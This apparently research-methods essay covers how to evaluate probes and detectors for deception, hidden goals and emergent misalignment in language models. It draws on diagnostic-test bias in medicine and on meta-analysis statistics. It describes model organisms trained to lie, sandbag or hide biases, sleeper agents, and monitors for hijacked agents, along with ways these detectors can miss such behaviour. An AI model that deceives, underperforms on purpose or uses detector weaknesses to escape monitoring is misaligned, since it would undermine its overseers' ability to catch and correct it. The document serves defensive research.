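*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations, with controls fine-tuned on secure code. A difference-in-means probe distinguished the two with 99.6% accuracy, so it was not just responding to training on code. It could still have been responding to the insecure code rather than to the wider misbehaviour. The probe also classifies single prompts, so the 99.6% does not show how well it would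 work on new training runs.

The team can check for this confusion without using any organisms by comparing the probe's score for each benign fine-tune with the score for its base model. If the fine-tune scores higher nearly every time, the probe responds to fine-tuning.

### Spectrum bias

Medical researchers have the same problem when they choose patients for a study. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*, warned that a test can look better than it is if the study includes too narrow a range of people with and without the disease. They gave two examples of tests that had raised high hopes and then disappointed doctors, including one for carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood marker for cancer.

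Researchers now call this spectrum bias. It is common in case-control studies, which recruit patients and controls separately. As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* puts it, the patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick" and the controls the "healthiest of the healthy".

In *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999) measured the effect across 184 studies of 218 tests. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. Studies with a separate control group had a ratio 3.0 times as high as studies of a single clinical population (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5). A threefold difference in this ratio can correspond to a modest difference in accuracy, since a test that is right for 80% of each group has a ratio of 16 and one that is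 right for about 87% has a ratio of 48.

*Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2006) found an even larger factor, 4.9, for studies that compared severe cases with healthy people. But the interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so this result alone does not establish an effect. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* found consistent evidence that case-control designs affect accuracy estimates.

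Tests on model organisms are case-control studies too. Researchers often train organisms to show a behaviour strongly, which makes it easier to detect. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between how often an organism put its hidden bias into words and how often an AI auditor discovered it. The controls usually have nothing wrong with them. A deployed model is more likely to have ordinary faults, such as flattering users or inventing facts, and a detector could mistake these for signs of a hidden goal. Controls with such faults would be the equivalent of patients with a different disease in a medical study.

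### The ovarian cancer blood test

Groups can also differ because researchers handled them differently. In 2002, a team reported in *The Lancet* that protein patterns in blood, measured with a mass spectrometer, could identify ovarian cancer almost perfectly. Baggerly, Coombes and Morris (2007), in *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data*, argue that the patterns in the team's dataset and two later ones could just as easily have come from how the laboratory processed the samples.

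In the third dataset, the signals at just two mass-to-charge ratios separated cancers from controls perfectly. One ratio was 2.79, far below the instrument's calibrated range, and Baggerly and colleagues expected only noise there. If even the noise differs between the groups, the laboratory probably handled their samples differently, which could affect every other measurement.

Another group had reported an apparent replication, in which 18 ratios chosen because they separated cancers from controls in the second dataset also did so perfectly in the third. But 18 ratios chosen at random worked almost as well. For 13 of the original 18, the signal was stronger in cancer patients in one dataset and weaker in the other.

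In later, higher-resolution data, the laboratory had run all the control samples before the cancer samples, and a machine breakdown mainly affected the later runs. The original team replied that it had planned this order and had never claimed to randomise those samples. Baggerly and colleagues answered that a claim of 100% accuracy is meaningful only if researchers have balanced or randomised known sources of variation such as run order.

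Randomising the samples would not have removed spectrum bias. *A critical assessment of SELDI-TOF-MS for biomarker discovery in serum and tissue* reports that earlier studies had compared patients with advanced ovarian cancer with healthy people, and that most of the proteins they found were general signs of inflammation. The assessment used patients with benign tumours as controls instead.

A team testing a probe could repeat the laboratory's mistake by training all its organisms first and all its controls a month later with newer software. Mixing the two in random order avoids this, both when training them and when generating transcripts.

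The noise test also works for probes. A probe for lying should not separate organisms from controls on the first few tokens of random web text, before anyone has asked the model a question. Minder and colleagues found traces of fine-tuning at those tokens, so a probe that responds to fine-tuning instead of lying is likely to fail the test. The test is less suitable for probes for hidden goals, because a model might represent a hidden goal all the time.

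Braun takes a similar precaution with probes for benchmark contamination. The probes read activations from before the model reaches the answer to a test question, because later activations could reveal whether the model is good at answering it. Braun also requires the comparison questions to be exchangeable with the suspect ones, meaning that the probe could not distinguish the two sets if there were no contamination.

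### A perfect test for sepsis

A test's results can depend heavily on the comparison group. Kolev and colleagues' sepsis test perfectly separated 28 patients from 25 healthy volunteers, but doctors have to recognise sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in people who are already very ill.

Kolev and colleagues derived a ten-gene formula from gene measurements in the blood of 242 sepsis patients and 42 healthy volunteers. They then applied the formula unchanged to the 53 new people, whose blood another hospital had analysed on a different type of device. The lowest score among the patients was 0.42 and the highest among the volunteers was 0.14, so the AUC was 1.000.

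They then compared sepsis patients with 75 other intensive-care patients who had no infection. In five-fold cross-validation, the AUC fell to 0.730, with a 95% interval from 0.642 to 0.818.

| | Against healthy volunteers | Against other intensive-care patients |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of the gene formula | 1.000 | 0.730 |
| AUC of age and sex alone | 0.884 | 0.542 |
| Controls correctly cleared at a threshold of 0.5 | 25 of 25 | 5 of 75 |
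| Shuffled-label formulas that did at least as well | 0 of 1,000 | 3 of 1,000 |
| Average AUC of random ten-gene panels | 0.960 | 0.659 |
| Random panels that did at least as well | 12.5% | 7.1% |

Age and sex alone, without any gene measurements, could provide much of the separation between sepsis patients and healthy volunteers. The sepsis patients in that comparison averaged 63 years old and 32% were women, while the volunteers averaged 45 and 80% were women. Age and sex barely distinguished sepsis patients from the other intensive-care patients, and matching those two groups on both left the AUC almost unchanged, at 0.733.

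The formula would also have been useless as an alarm in intensive care, since it classified 70 of the 75 uninfected patients as septic. Its threshold made sense only for telling sick people from healthy ones.

For the AUC of 1.000, Kolev and colleagues reported the one-sided lower bound of 0.887 described earlier and no two-sided interval. They noted that an empty cell in a results table can look like an omission, which makes it tempting to fill the cell using any formula that returns two numbers. They explained why the interval was missing and reported the size of the gap between the groups' scores.

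The AUC of 0.730 is well below that bound, but the two results are compatible because the bound applies only to comparisons between patients and healthy volunteers like these. Refitting the formula does not explain the difference, since the original formula scored 0.733 against the same intensive-care patients. The 0.730 figure is provisional because it comes from a single cohort and the data do not show whether the two groups of patients were equally ill.

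### Shuffled labels and random directions

Kolev and colleagues ran two negative controls, which are tests that should fail if the result means what it appears to mean. In one, a label permutation, they shuffled the training labels 1,000 times. After each shuffle, they selected genes, fitted a formula, and tested it on people with their true labels. None of these formulas reached an AUC of 1.000, which gives a *p*-value of 0.001.

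For the random panels, they kept the true labels but chose ten genes at random, 2,000 times, and fitted a formula to each set in the usual way. One in eight of these formulas also had an AUC of 1.000. When they drew the random genes from the 300 that their own method had shortlisted, two thirds did. Because 83% of all the genes they considered differed significantly between sepsis patients and healthy people, almost any ten could distinguish the groups. Their formula had picked up a real difference between the groups, but many other sets of ten genes worked just as well.

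A team with a probe can run both tests. When it shuffles the labels as described earlier, it should look at the spread of the resulting AUCs as well as the *p*-value. By the usual calculation, the AUC of a useless detector tested on 28 patients and 25 volunteers has a standard deviation of 0.08. The AUCs of the shuffled sepsis formulas had a standard deviation of 0.25, because the groups differed in so many genes that even an arbitrary formula often separated them well, in one direction or the other. A spread much wider than the usual calculation predicts is a warning that the groups are easy to separate.

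For a probe, the equivalent of a random gene panel is a random direction in activation space. The team draws perhaps 2,000 directions, scores the twelve models along each, and counts how many give an AUC at least as high as the probe's. If organisms and controls did not differ, about one direction in 924 would separate them perfectly. If one in eight random directions does so, a perfect score is poor evidence that the probe's direction is specific to lying.

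This can easily happen when the groups differ in many ways at once. Suppose fine-tuning shifts each of 5,000 independent activation dimensions by three standard deviations. If the team used training data to set the sign of each direction, half of all random directions would have an AUC of at least 0.92.

The choice of random directions affects how strict the test is. In their experiments on replacing activations, Minder and colleagues used the difference between the model's activations at two random tokens, because purely random vectors may point in directions that the model hardly uses. A team that trains its probe can also copy the sepsis study more closely by picking random sets of activation dimensions and training a probe on each. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* includes a random-direction control, and its result for one of the models,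 Gemma, was borderline and depended on the random seed.

Neither test rules out confounding. If the controls are models that were not fine-tuned, a probe that detects fine-tuning can pass both, because it relies on the true labels and does better than random directions. The sepsis formula passed the permutation test in a comparison where age and sex alone had an AUC of 0.884.

To expose a confounder, the team needs better controls, or at least an AUC for the irrelevant differences alone. For language models, these differences could include the size of the weight change, the number of training steps and the average answer length. If they separate organisms from controls about as well as the probe does, the team has little evidence that the probe detects anything else.

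### Organisms that may not be lying

Good controls do not help if the model organisms lack the behaviour they are labelled as having. Tests of lie detectors are especially vulnerable to wrong labels, because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes something else. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers do not yet have the examples they need to evaluate these detectors. They focus on strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something.

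A model organism may have learned a reflex rather than a strategy. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, because whining has got it into the garden before. They think a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably similar, and they have the same doubt about the sleeper agents that MacDiarmid and colleagues used to test their probe. To tell a reflex from a strategy, researchers would have to change what the model believes about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes.

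A model may also sincerely believe what it says. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, and it was very hard to get it to say otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the plain instruction changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, its claim was not a lie.

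Role-play is harder to classify. In one scenario from a common honesty test, the model plays a secret agent who has to tell the president whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer, but it also described the agent's posture and voice, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often guessed AI safety researchers.

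They had hoped that fine-tuning would avoid these problems, because researchers choose what the model learns. They became less optimistic for three reasons. Ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does rather than what it believes. Training on documents that state a false fact implants the belief only in some cases, so researchers still have to check whether it worked. And researchers can't check by asking the model once they have trained it to hide the belief.

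Wrong labels can make a bad detector look better than a good one. Suppose all six of the team's organisms are labeled as liars, but two sincerely believe what they say. A perfect lie detector would rank the four liars above all the controls but could not tell the other two from the controls. Its AUC would average 0.83, and the detector would separate the two groups perfectly in only one study out of 28. If the controls had not been fine-tuned, a detector of fine-tuning would separate the groups perfectly every time.

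Detectors developed on simpler cases might generalise to strategic deception, but nobody can test whether they do without reliable examples of it. Smith and colleagues do not claim that detectors will fail on it.

### Four detectors on verified lies

Cooney and colleagues tried to solve the label problem by checking what their 13 organisms believed. They first surveyed seven families of published organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One organism, which should have believed its user was female, assumed the user was male 23% of the time. The builders of another family, which deliberately does badly on tests, had written that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

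The new organisms write out their reasoning before they answer. One that believes its user is female reasons that it should deny knowing this, then tells the user it has no information about their gender. Cooney and colleagues kept an answer only if the reasoning showed the hidden belief.

They also tested some of the beliefs in new situations. For example, when asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender, the organism used feminine forms. In such tests, the gender organisms acted on their belief in 60% of cases when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. The organisms that underperform at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems.

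Cooney and colleagues then tested four detectors. The first was the judge that reads the organism's reasoning. The second was a probe from Apollo Research, whose published detection rate they found to be too high. The third, the Did-You-Lie probe, reads the model's activations when it answers yes or no to whether it has just lied. The fourth asks the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and uses the probabilities of the two answers. For the three detectors that do not read the reasoning, they set the threshold so that each would flag 1% of ordinary answers.

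They compared the results with those for lies that the unmodified models told because a prompt had induced them to:

| Detector | Median balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Median balanced accuracy, trained organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Two of the three detectors did little or no better than guessing, partly because their preset thresholds were badly placed.

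Cooney and colleagues also tested unmodified models that had only been told to act like the gender organisms, to find out whether fine-tuning or the type of lie caused the poor results. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did badly, so they don't seem to work on this type of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop.

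The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained organisms, but the verification method favoured it. Cooney and colleagues discarded answers whose reasoning did not show the belief, and those are the lies a judge is most likely to miss. Suppose a judge catches 90% of lies that the reasoning reveals and 10% of those it does not. If the two kinds are equally common, the judge catches 50% of all lies, but its detection rate would be 90% in a test that discards the unrevealed ones.

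Ransohoff and Feinstein also warned that a study can overstate a test's accuracy unless researchers interpret the test and establish the true diagnosis independently. Full independence is hard to achieve for lie detectors, because finding out what a model really believes is itself a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues point out that an evaluation can then include only lies that some method can already detect.

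A team can reduce the bias by verifying beliefs with evidence that none of its detectors use. The French translations could provide such evidence, because the choice of feminine forms reveals the belief without anyone reading the reasoning. The team could then keep lies where the reasoning doesn't reveal the belief. It would still have to assume that a belief the model acts on in a translation is also present when the model denies it. Gemini's switch to being Qwen suggests that beliefs may not always carry over from one prompt to another.

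## How results change with the way organisms are built

Organisms with verified beliefs and well-matched controls can still give a misleading result if the team built them all the same way. There are many ways to instil a behaviour in a model, but most teams use one or two. Each organism is one draw from a large set of possible models with the same behaviour. A claim about detecting the behaviour in general depends on how much the detector's results vary across that set.

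### One behaviour, many recipes

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They instilled each of three harmless behaviours in two small base models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, which have about a billion parameters each. The behaviours were false beliefs about baking cakes (such as that the oven should be heated to 450°F), a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the topic is military.

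They used seven training methods. Three of them fine-tune a finished model on different material:

- sample conversations that show the behaviour
- synthetic documents that mention it in passing, such as news articles and advertisements
- pairs of answers in which the preferred answer shows it, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO)

Three more do the same but mix in an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated DPO, builds the behaviour into the data from OLMo's own preference-training stage, which is closer to how a model might pick up a behaviour by accident.

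Three behaviours, two base models and seven methods make 42 organisms. Another 14 repeat the OLMo cake organisms with the training data in a different order, and five repeat submarine organisms with newly generated data, for a total of 61.

An organism that shows its behaviour more often may be easier to detect. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until organisms with the same behaviour and base model showed it about equally often. In the OLMo organisms, the cake beliefs appeared in 23% to 31% of answers to relevant prompts, the food preference in 9% to 15%, and the submarines in 75% to 81%.

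They then tried to identify each behaviour from the organism's activations on unrelated prompts. Their main tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. A second language model guessed the behaviour from these descriptions, and a judge given the correct answer marked the guess. There were no control models, but when the judge checked guesses about organisms with one behaviour against the answer for another, it accepted at most 6.4% of them.

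Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 "students" by distillation. Each was a clean copy of one base model, trained on answers from a teacher organism built on the other. For some students, the teacher was instead a model that had only been told to show the behaviour. The students showed the behaviour as often as their teachers, but the oracle was much worse at reading them.

| Organisms | Average accuracy with the activation oracle |
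|---|---|
| All trained organisms | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| All students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers fine-tuned with DPO | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated DPO teachers | 4.8% |

A team that happened to test the oracle on distilled organisms would have reached a very different conclusion from a team that used ordinary fine-tuning. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data are often written in an unnatural style that leaves a mark the oracle can read, while a distilled student learns only from its teacher's ordinary answers. Distillation may not always make organisms harder to read, since the oracle read students of instructed models fairly well. But some of those students also showed the behaviour on unrelated prompts, which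 makes the comparison hard to interpret.

These averages do not reliably rank the recipes, because the easiest recipe to read varied with the behaviour, the tool and sometimes the base model. Integrated DPO was the most consistent, with the lowest or second-lowest score in almost every comparison that used the oracle or steering (adding the organism's average change in activations back into the model to exaggerate its effect). But it did not score near the bottom for the Italian food organisms with the logit lens, which translates activations directly into words.

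Mixing in unrelated data also had unpredictable effects. In eight comparisons on OLMo organisms, it clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues had found that mixing reliably weakens the traces of fine-tuning, but a team that relied on this result could easily have been wrong to expect its organisms to be harder to detect. Generating new training data for the submarine behaviour also changed the ranking of methods and generally made the organisms harder to read.

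### New seeds and new recipes

Changing the order of the training data made little difference. Szablewski and colleagues trained each of the seven OLMo cake organisms with three different orderings, and the three versions of nearly every organism gave similar results. Results differed much more between training methods.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the tools did poorly on cake organisms in general, which left the scores little room to vary. Szablewski and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the check on a behaviour that the tools detect more easily. Seeds could also matter more for a behaviour that models learn in only some training runs.

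Still, a rough calculation shows why extra seeds add little. Suppose recipes account for 95% of the variance in a detector's results and seeds for 5%. Two organisms from the same recipe then have a correlation of 0.95, and by the design effect, six seeds of one recipe are worth

$$\frac{6}{1+5\times0.95}=1.04$$

organisms for a claim about other recipes. Six recipes with one seed each are worth six. Even if seeds accounted for half of the variance, six of them would be worth only 1.7 organisms.

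A team that can build only six organisms should therefore vary the recipe before the seed. This takes a similar amount of computing, since each of the six fine-tuning methods took about half an hour on one GPU, though integrated DPO took about four hours on four GPUs. Each new recipe also needs new training data and its own matched controls.

### General ability and readability

Wang and colleagues suspected that the differences between recipes arose because some recipes damage the model. For example, two cake organisms could show the behaviour equally often, yet one chatted normally while the other got stuck repeating itself.

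Researchers gave 19 of the OLMo organisms a standard general-knowledge exam, MMLU, and measured how much probability the logit lens put on words related to the hidden behaviour. After they subtracted each behaviour's average from both measures, the rank correlation was 0.76, meaning that hidden behaviours tended to be easier to detect in more capable organisms. Deployed models are usually capable, so tests on damaged organisms could underestimate how well the logit lens works.

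A rough interval for a correlation *r* from *n* cases uses Fisher's transformation:

$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \mathrm{SE}(z)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}.$$

Here *z* is 0.996 and its standard error is 1/√16, or 0.25. The 95% interval for *z* is 0.51 to 1.49, which converts back to a correlation between 0.47 and 0.90. Wang and colleagues report a slightly wider interval, from 0.39 to 0.92.

Both intervals treat the 19 organisms as independent. But the organisms share one base model, three behaviours and seven recipes, and most of the correlation comes from the difference between the nine organisms that used DPO and the ten that didn't. A randomly chosen DPO organism scored higher than a randomly chosen non-DPO organism with probability 0.90 on the exam and 0.96 on readability. Any other difference between DPO and the other methods could therefore explain the correlation. If the seven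 recipes were the independent units, the same formula would give an interval from 0.02 to 0.96.

The correlation was also the largest of the 16 that Wang and colleagues calculated. It remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, but it applies only to the logit lens on the organism's own activations. When they applied the lens to the difference between the organism and its base model, the correlation was 0.16. For the activation oracle, it was −0.08 on the difference and −0.31 on the organism's own activations.

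Another of their data sets shows how easily such a correlation can arise. It contains 80 organisms that each follow a hidden rule when deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. AI agents with various tools recovered the rules of more capable organisms more accurately. But so did an agent that saw only ten of the organism's decisions and had no other access to it, so the organism's exam score could not have helped that agent. Simple rules were easier to guess and did less damage to the organism during training. Once Wang and colleagues controlled for simplicity, the correlations shrank towards zero.

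They then retrained the same 80 organisms with DPO, which left each rule unchanged. Changes in ability and naturalness explained about 25% of the variance in how much the logit lens agent improved. This is better evidence because the complexity of the rule cannot explain it. But in a third set of organisms, with biases in medical reasoning, the direction of the effect depended on the bias. Organisms with a racial bias revealed more if they were better at medicine (a correlation of 0.49), while those with a gender bias revealed less if they were better at chat (−0.40). General ability is worth measuring for every organism, but its effect is too inconsistent to use for correcting a detector's results.

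### Random-effects models

If nobody can predict which recipes will be hard, a team can at least estimate how much results vary. The standard tool is a random-effects model, which medical researchers use to combine studies whose true results differ. For the AUC $y_i$ measured on organism family *i*, the model is

$$y_i=\mu+u_i+e_i.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all families of the kind, $u_i$ is family *i*'s true difference from that average, and $e_i$ is measurement error. The $u_i$ have variance $\tau^2$ and the $e_i$ have variance $\sigma_i^2$. More transcripts reduce $\sigma_i^2$ but not $\tau^2$. The error $e_i$ also includes randomness in the detector. When Wang and colleagues ran one agent five times on the same organism, its accuracy ranged from 0.47 to 0.87.

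If every family has the same measurement variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the observed results minus $\sigma^2$ estimates $\tau^2$. Otherwise, the usual method weights each family by $1/(\sigma_i^2+\hat\tau^2)$. A family with many transcripts then gets more weight, but it cannot dominate when the families really differ.

van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, show what happens without this. They tested a formula for predicting death after brain injury on 2,081 patients from 35 hospitals and calculated a version of the AUC for each hospital. Assuming one true value for all hospitals, they got averages from 0.75 to 0.84 depending on how they weighted the hospitals. The random-effects average was 0.77, with a standard deviation between hospitals of 0.085.

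The average alone is an incomplete result because it doesn't show how much results vary. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) compares eight real trials, whose results were similar, with 80 invented trials, whose results varied enormously. The two sets had the same estimated mean and standard error because the larger number of invented trials made up for their greater variation. A doctor would draw very different conclusions from the two sets.

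Higgins and colleagues require only that the families be exchangeable, which here means that before seeing the results, the team has no reason to expect a higher AUC from one family than from another. The families do not have to be a random sample of a real population, which would be hard to define for training recipes. If the team expects distilled organisms to be harder to detect, pooling them with the rest violates exchangeability, so it should analyse them separately or include distillation in the model as a known factor.

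### The average family and the next one

A random-effects analysis can produce two very different intervals. The confidence interval for $\mu$ shows how precisely the team knows the average AUC over families, while the prediction interval shows where the next family's AUC is likely to fall, which is usually what a user of the detector wants to know. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) defines a 95% prediction interval as one that covers 95% of the distribution of true effects on average over repeated studies, so any single interval may cover more or less.

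For *k* families, Higgins and colleagues propose the interval

$$\hat\mu\pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2+\mathrm{SE}(\hat\mu)^2}.$$

The first term under the root allows for differences between families, and the second for error in the estimated average. The multiplier comes from a *t*-distribution with *k* − 2 degrees of freedom because $\tau^2$ is itself an estimate. *When should meta-analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* (2018) describes this choice of multiplier as an ad hoc modification.

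Suppose a team tests its detector on four organism families and gets AUCs of 0.95, 0.91, 0.86 and 0.78. Each AUC comes from so many transcripts that measurement error is negligible. The team converts the AUCs to logits so that the confidence limits for AUC stay below 1. The four logits are 2.94, 2.31, 1.82 and 1.27, and their mean is 2.08, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.89. Their standard deviation is 0.72, so the standard error of the mean is 0.36.

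- For the average family, the 95% interval is 2.08 ± 3.18 × 0.36, or 0.95 to 3.22. As an AUC, that is **0.72 to 0.96**.
- For the next family, it is 2.08 ± 4.30 × √(0.72² + 0.36²), or −1.36 to 5.53. As an AUC, that is **0.20 to 0.996**.

All four results look respectable, but the prediction interval includes performance worse than guessing. The interval is wide mainly because four families are too few to estimate precisely how much families vary. A 95% interval for $\tau$ runs from 0.41 to 2.67.

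If further families had the same mean and standard deviation, the intervals would narrow as follows:

| Families | 95% interval for the average AUC | 95% prediction interval for the next family |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.72 to 0.96 | 0.20 to 0.996 |
| 8 | 0.82 to 0.94 | 0.56 to 0.98 |
| 14 | 0.84 to 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 40 | 0.86 to 0.91 | 0.65 to 0.97 |
| Unlimited | 0.89 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Testing more families eventually shrinks the interval for the average to a point, but the prediction interval cannot become narrower than the real spread among families. Most of the narrowing comes from going from four families to eight. In the brain-injury study, the prediction interval still ran from 0.60 to 0.95 with 35 hospitals.

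With four families, the lower limit also depends heavily on the assumptions. The interval would be 0.39 to 0.99 with three degrees of freedom, which is the exact choice when measurement error is negligible and the logits are normally distributed. Without the logit transformation, the formula from Higgins and colleagues would give 0.52 to 1.23. Simulations in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* support using the logit scale, because AUCs from different studies are closest to normally distributed on it. But van Klaveren and colleagues found that the results from their hospitals fitted a normal distribution better without the transformation. Four families are too few to show which scale is right.

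Partlett and Riley (2016), in *Random effects meta-analysis*, simulated 10,000 analyses for each of many scenarios to see how often such intervals contain the value they are meant to capture. The usual interval for the average, which extends 1.96 standard errors each way, had only 82% coverage with three studies and 88% with five, even when the studies were equally large and differed strongly. The Hartung–Knapp interval, the version in the example, had about 95%. Prediction intervals also had about 95% coverage with five or more studies in that scenario. When measurement error was as large as the true variation, their coverage fell to 89% with seven studies and 88% with ten. A team should therefore collect enough transcripts to make measurement error small within each family. The simulations drew the true effects from a normal distribution, so they do not show how well the intervals work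 when one family is an extreme outlier.

A simpler method doesn't need a normal distribution. If five families are exchangeable, each is equally likely to have the lowest AUC. Before the study, there was therefore a 20% chance that the fifth family would score below the other four, and the same chance that it would score above them. This makes the range from the lowest to the highest of the four results a 60% prediction interval, which in the example is 0.78 to 0.95. With *k* families tested, the level is (*k* − 1)/(*k* + 1). *Analytic methodology for demographic variation analyses* uses this method for a survey of 22 countries, where the level is 91%. Reaching 95% would take 39 families. Unlike the logit method, the range still works if the detector's AUC is exactly 1 on one of the families.

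### When the mix of families changes

Many papers pool all their organisms and report one AUC, which depends on how many organisms come from each family. If the four families in the example share one set of controls, the pooled AUC is the average of the family AUCs, weighted by the number of organisms. The same detector then has a pooled AUC of 0.875 with equal numbers from each family, 0.92 if 70% of the organisms come from the easiest family and 10% from each of the others, and 0.82 if 70% come from the hardest.

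The averages that Szablewski and colleagues report depend on the mix of organisms in the same way. The activation oracle's accuracy would be about 29% on a benchmark with equal numbers of trained organisms and students, although its accuracy is not close to 29% on either group alone.

Pooling can do more damage when each family has its own controls, because the AUC then also compares organisms from one family with controls from another. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* constructs an extreme case. Detector A ranks every organism above every control from the same family, but its scores differ so much between families that the family decides all other comparisons. If half the models in each family are organisms and family *i* makes up a share $q_i$ of the total, a random organism and a random control come from the same family with probability $\sum q_i^2$.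 Detector A is always right about those pairs and right about half of the rest, so its pooled AUC is

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\sum_i q_i^2.$$

With four equally common families, detector A's pooled AUC is 0.625. If detector B has an AUC of 0.70 whatever the mix of families, it scores higher than A in the pooled test, even though A is perfect within every family. If one family grows to 70% and the other three shrink to 10% each, A's pooled AUC rises to 0.76, above B's.

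Such reversals also occur in real data. The same paper compared 35 methods for estimating how likely a language model's answer is to be wrong, using 11,019 saved answers to questions from four tasks. In 66 of the 595 pairs of methods, one method won on all four tasks but lost on some mixture of them. All 66 reversals disappeared after a rank adjustment gave each method's scores the same distribution in every task.

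A team can make the same adjustment by converting scores to ranks within each family, but only if it knows which family a model belongs to. This is easy to find out in a benchmark, but usually impossible for a model being checked for unknown behaviours. Changing the weights given to each family also covers only families the team has already tested, so a detector that does well under every mixture of four families may still fail on a fifth.

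## Thresholds, false alarms and the number of models needed

Anyone who uses a detector has to decide which scores should raise an alarm. The AUC is of limited help because it averages over all thresholds, many of which would produce far too many false alarms. If a person has to investigate every alarm, the highest tolerable false positive rate may be 1% or lower, which corresponds to only the far left edge of the ROC curve.

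Detectors with the same AUC can differ greatly at that edge. All three of these have an AUC of 0.9:

| Detector | Detection rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| Scores 90% of organisms above every control and 10% below every control | 90% |
| Normal scores with equal spread | 30% |
| Scores 10% of controls above every organism and 90% below every organism | 0% |

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) found similar gaps in real monitors. One that flagged high-stakes inputs had an AUC of 0.957 and caught 64% of them at a threshold set for 5% false alarms. Another, which predicted refusals, had a lower AUC of 0.935 but caught 72%. A third, which predicted whether an AI agent would obey a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output, had an AUC of 0.922 and caught none of 38 cases. Gao had planned for at least 40 cases and treats this result as tentative.

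The third monitor's AUC compared single attempts, but Gao ran each case ten times and counted a false alarm if any safe attempt triggered the monitor. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten attempts have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% chance of at least one. Similarly, if a team flagged a model whenever any of its 200 transcripts set off a probe, a 1% false positive rate per transcript would lead it to flag 87% of clean models.

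### When bad cases are rare

Suppose a detector catches 96% of bad cases, has a false positive rate of 1%, and monitors a system in which one case in 1,000 is bad. Of 100,000 cases, 100 are bad, and the detector catches 96 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 good cases, or 999. Only 96 of the 1,095 alarms, about 9%, are correct.

This share is the detector's precision. If π is the share of cases that are bad, then

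$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}},$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Catching all 100 bad cases would barely raise the precision, but cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

A precision of 9% can be good enough if an alarm only sends a transcript to a reviewer, who then reads 1,095 transcripts instead of 100,000 and finds nearly all the bad ones. It would be much too low if every alarm shut down an agent.

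Test sets usually contain a far higher share of bad cases than real use does. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. One of their own detectors, with an AUC of 0.879, had a precision of 7.6% at a 2% attack rate, or about 12 false alarms for every correct alarm. By the formula above, the same detector would have a precision of about 80% if half the sessions were attacks.

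Precision also depends on the kind of harmless sessions. When Abbasi and colleagues varied the share of harmless sessions that are easy to mistake for attacks, precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%.

### A detection rate that fell from 96% to 73%

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the Apollo deception probe mentioned earlier. According to Cooney and colleagues' summary, it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this performance only by following the released code where it appeared to differ from the published method.

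The method is meant to score each answer by averaging its token scores, then set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary answers exceed it. The code instead set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the ordinary answers. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold by answer, the detection rate on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

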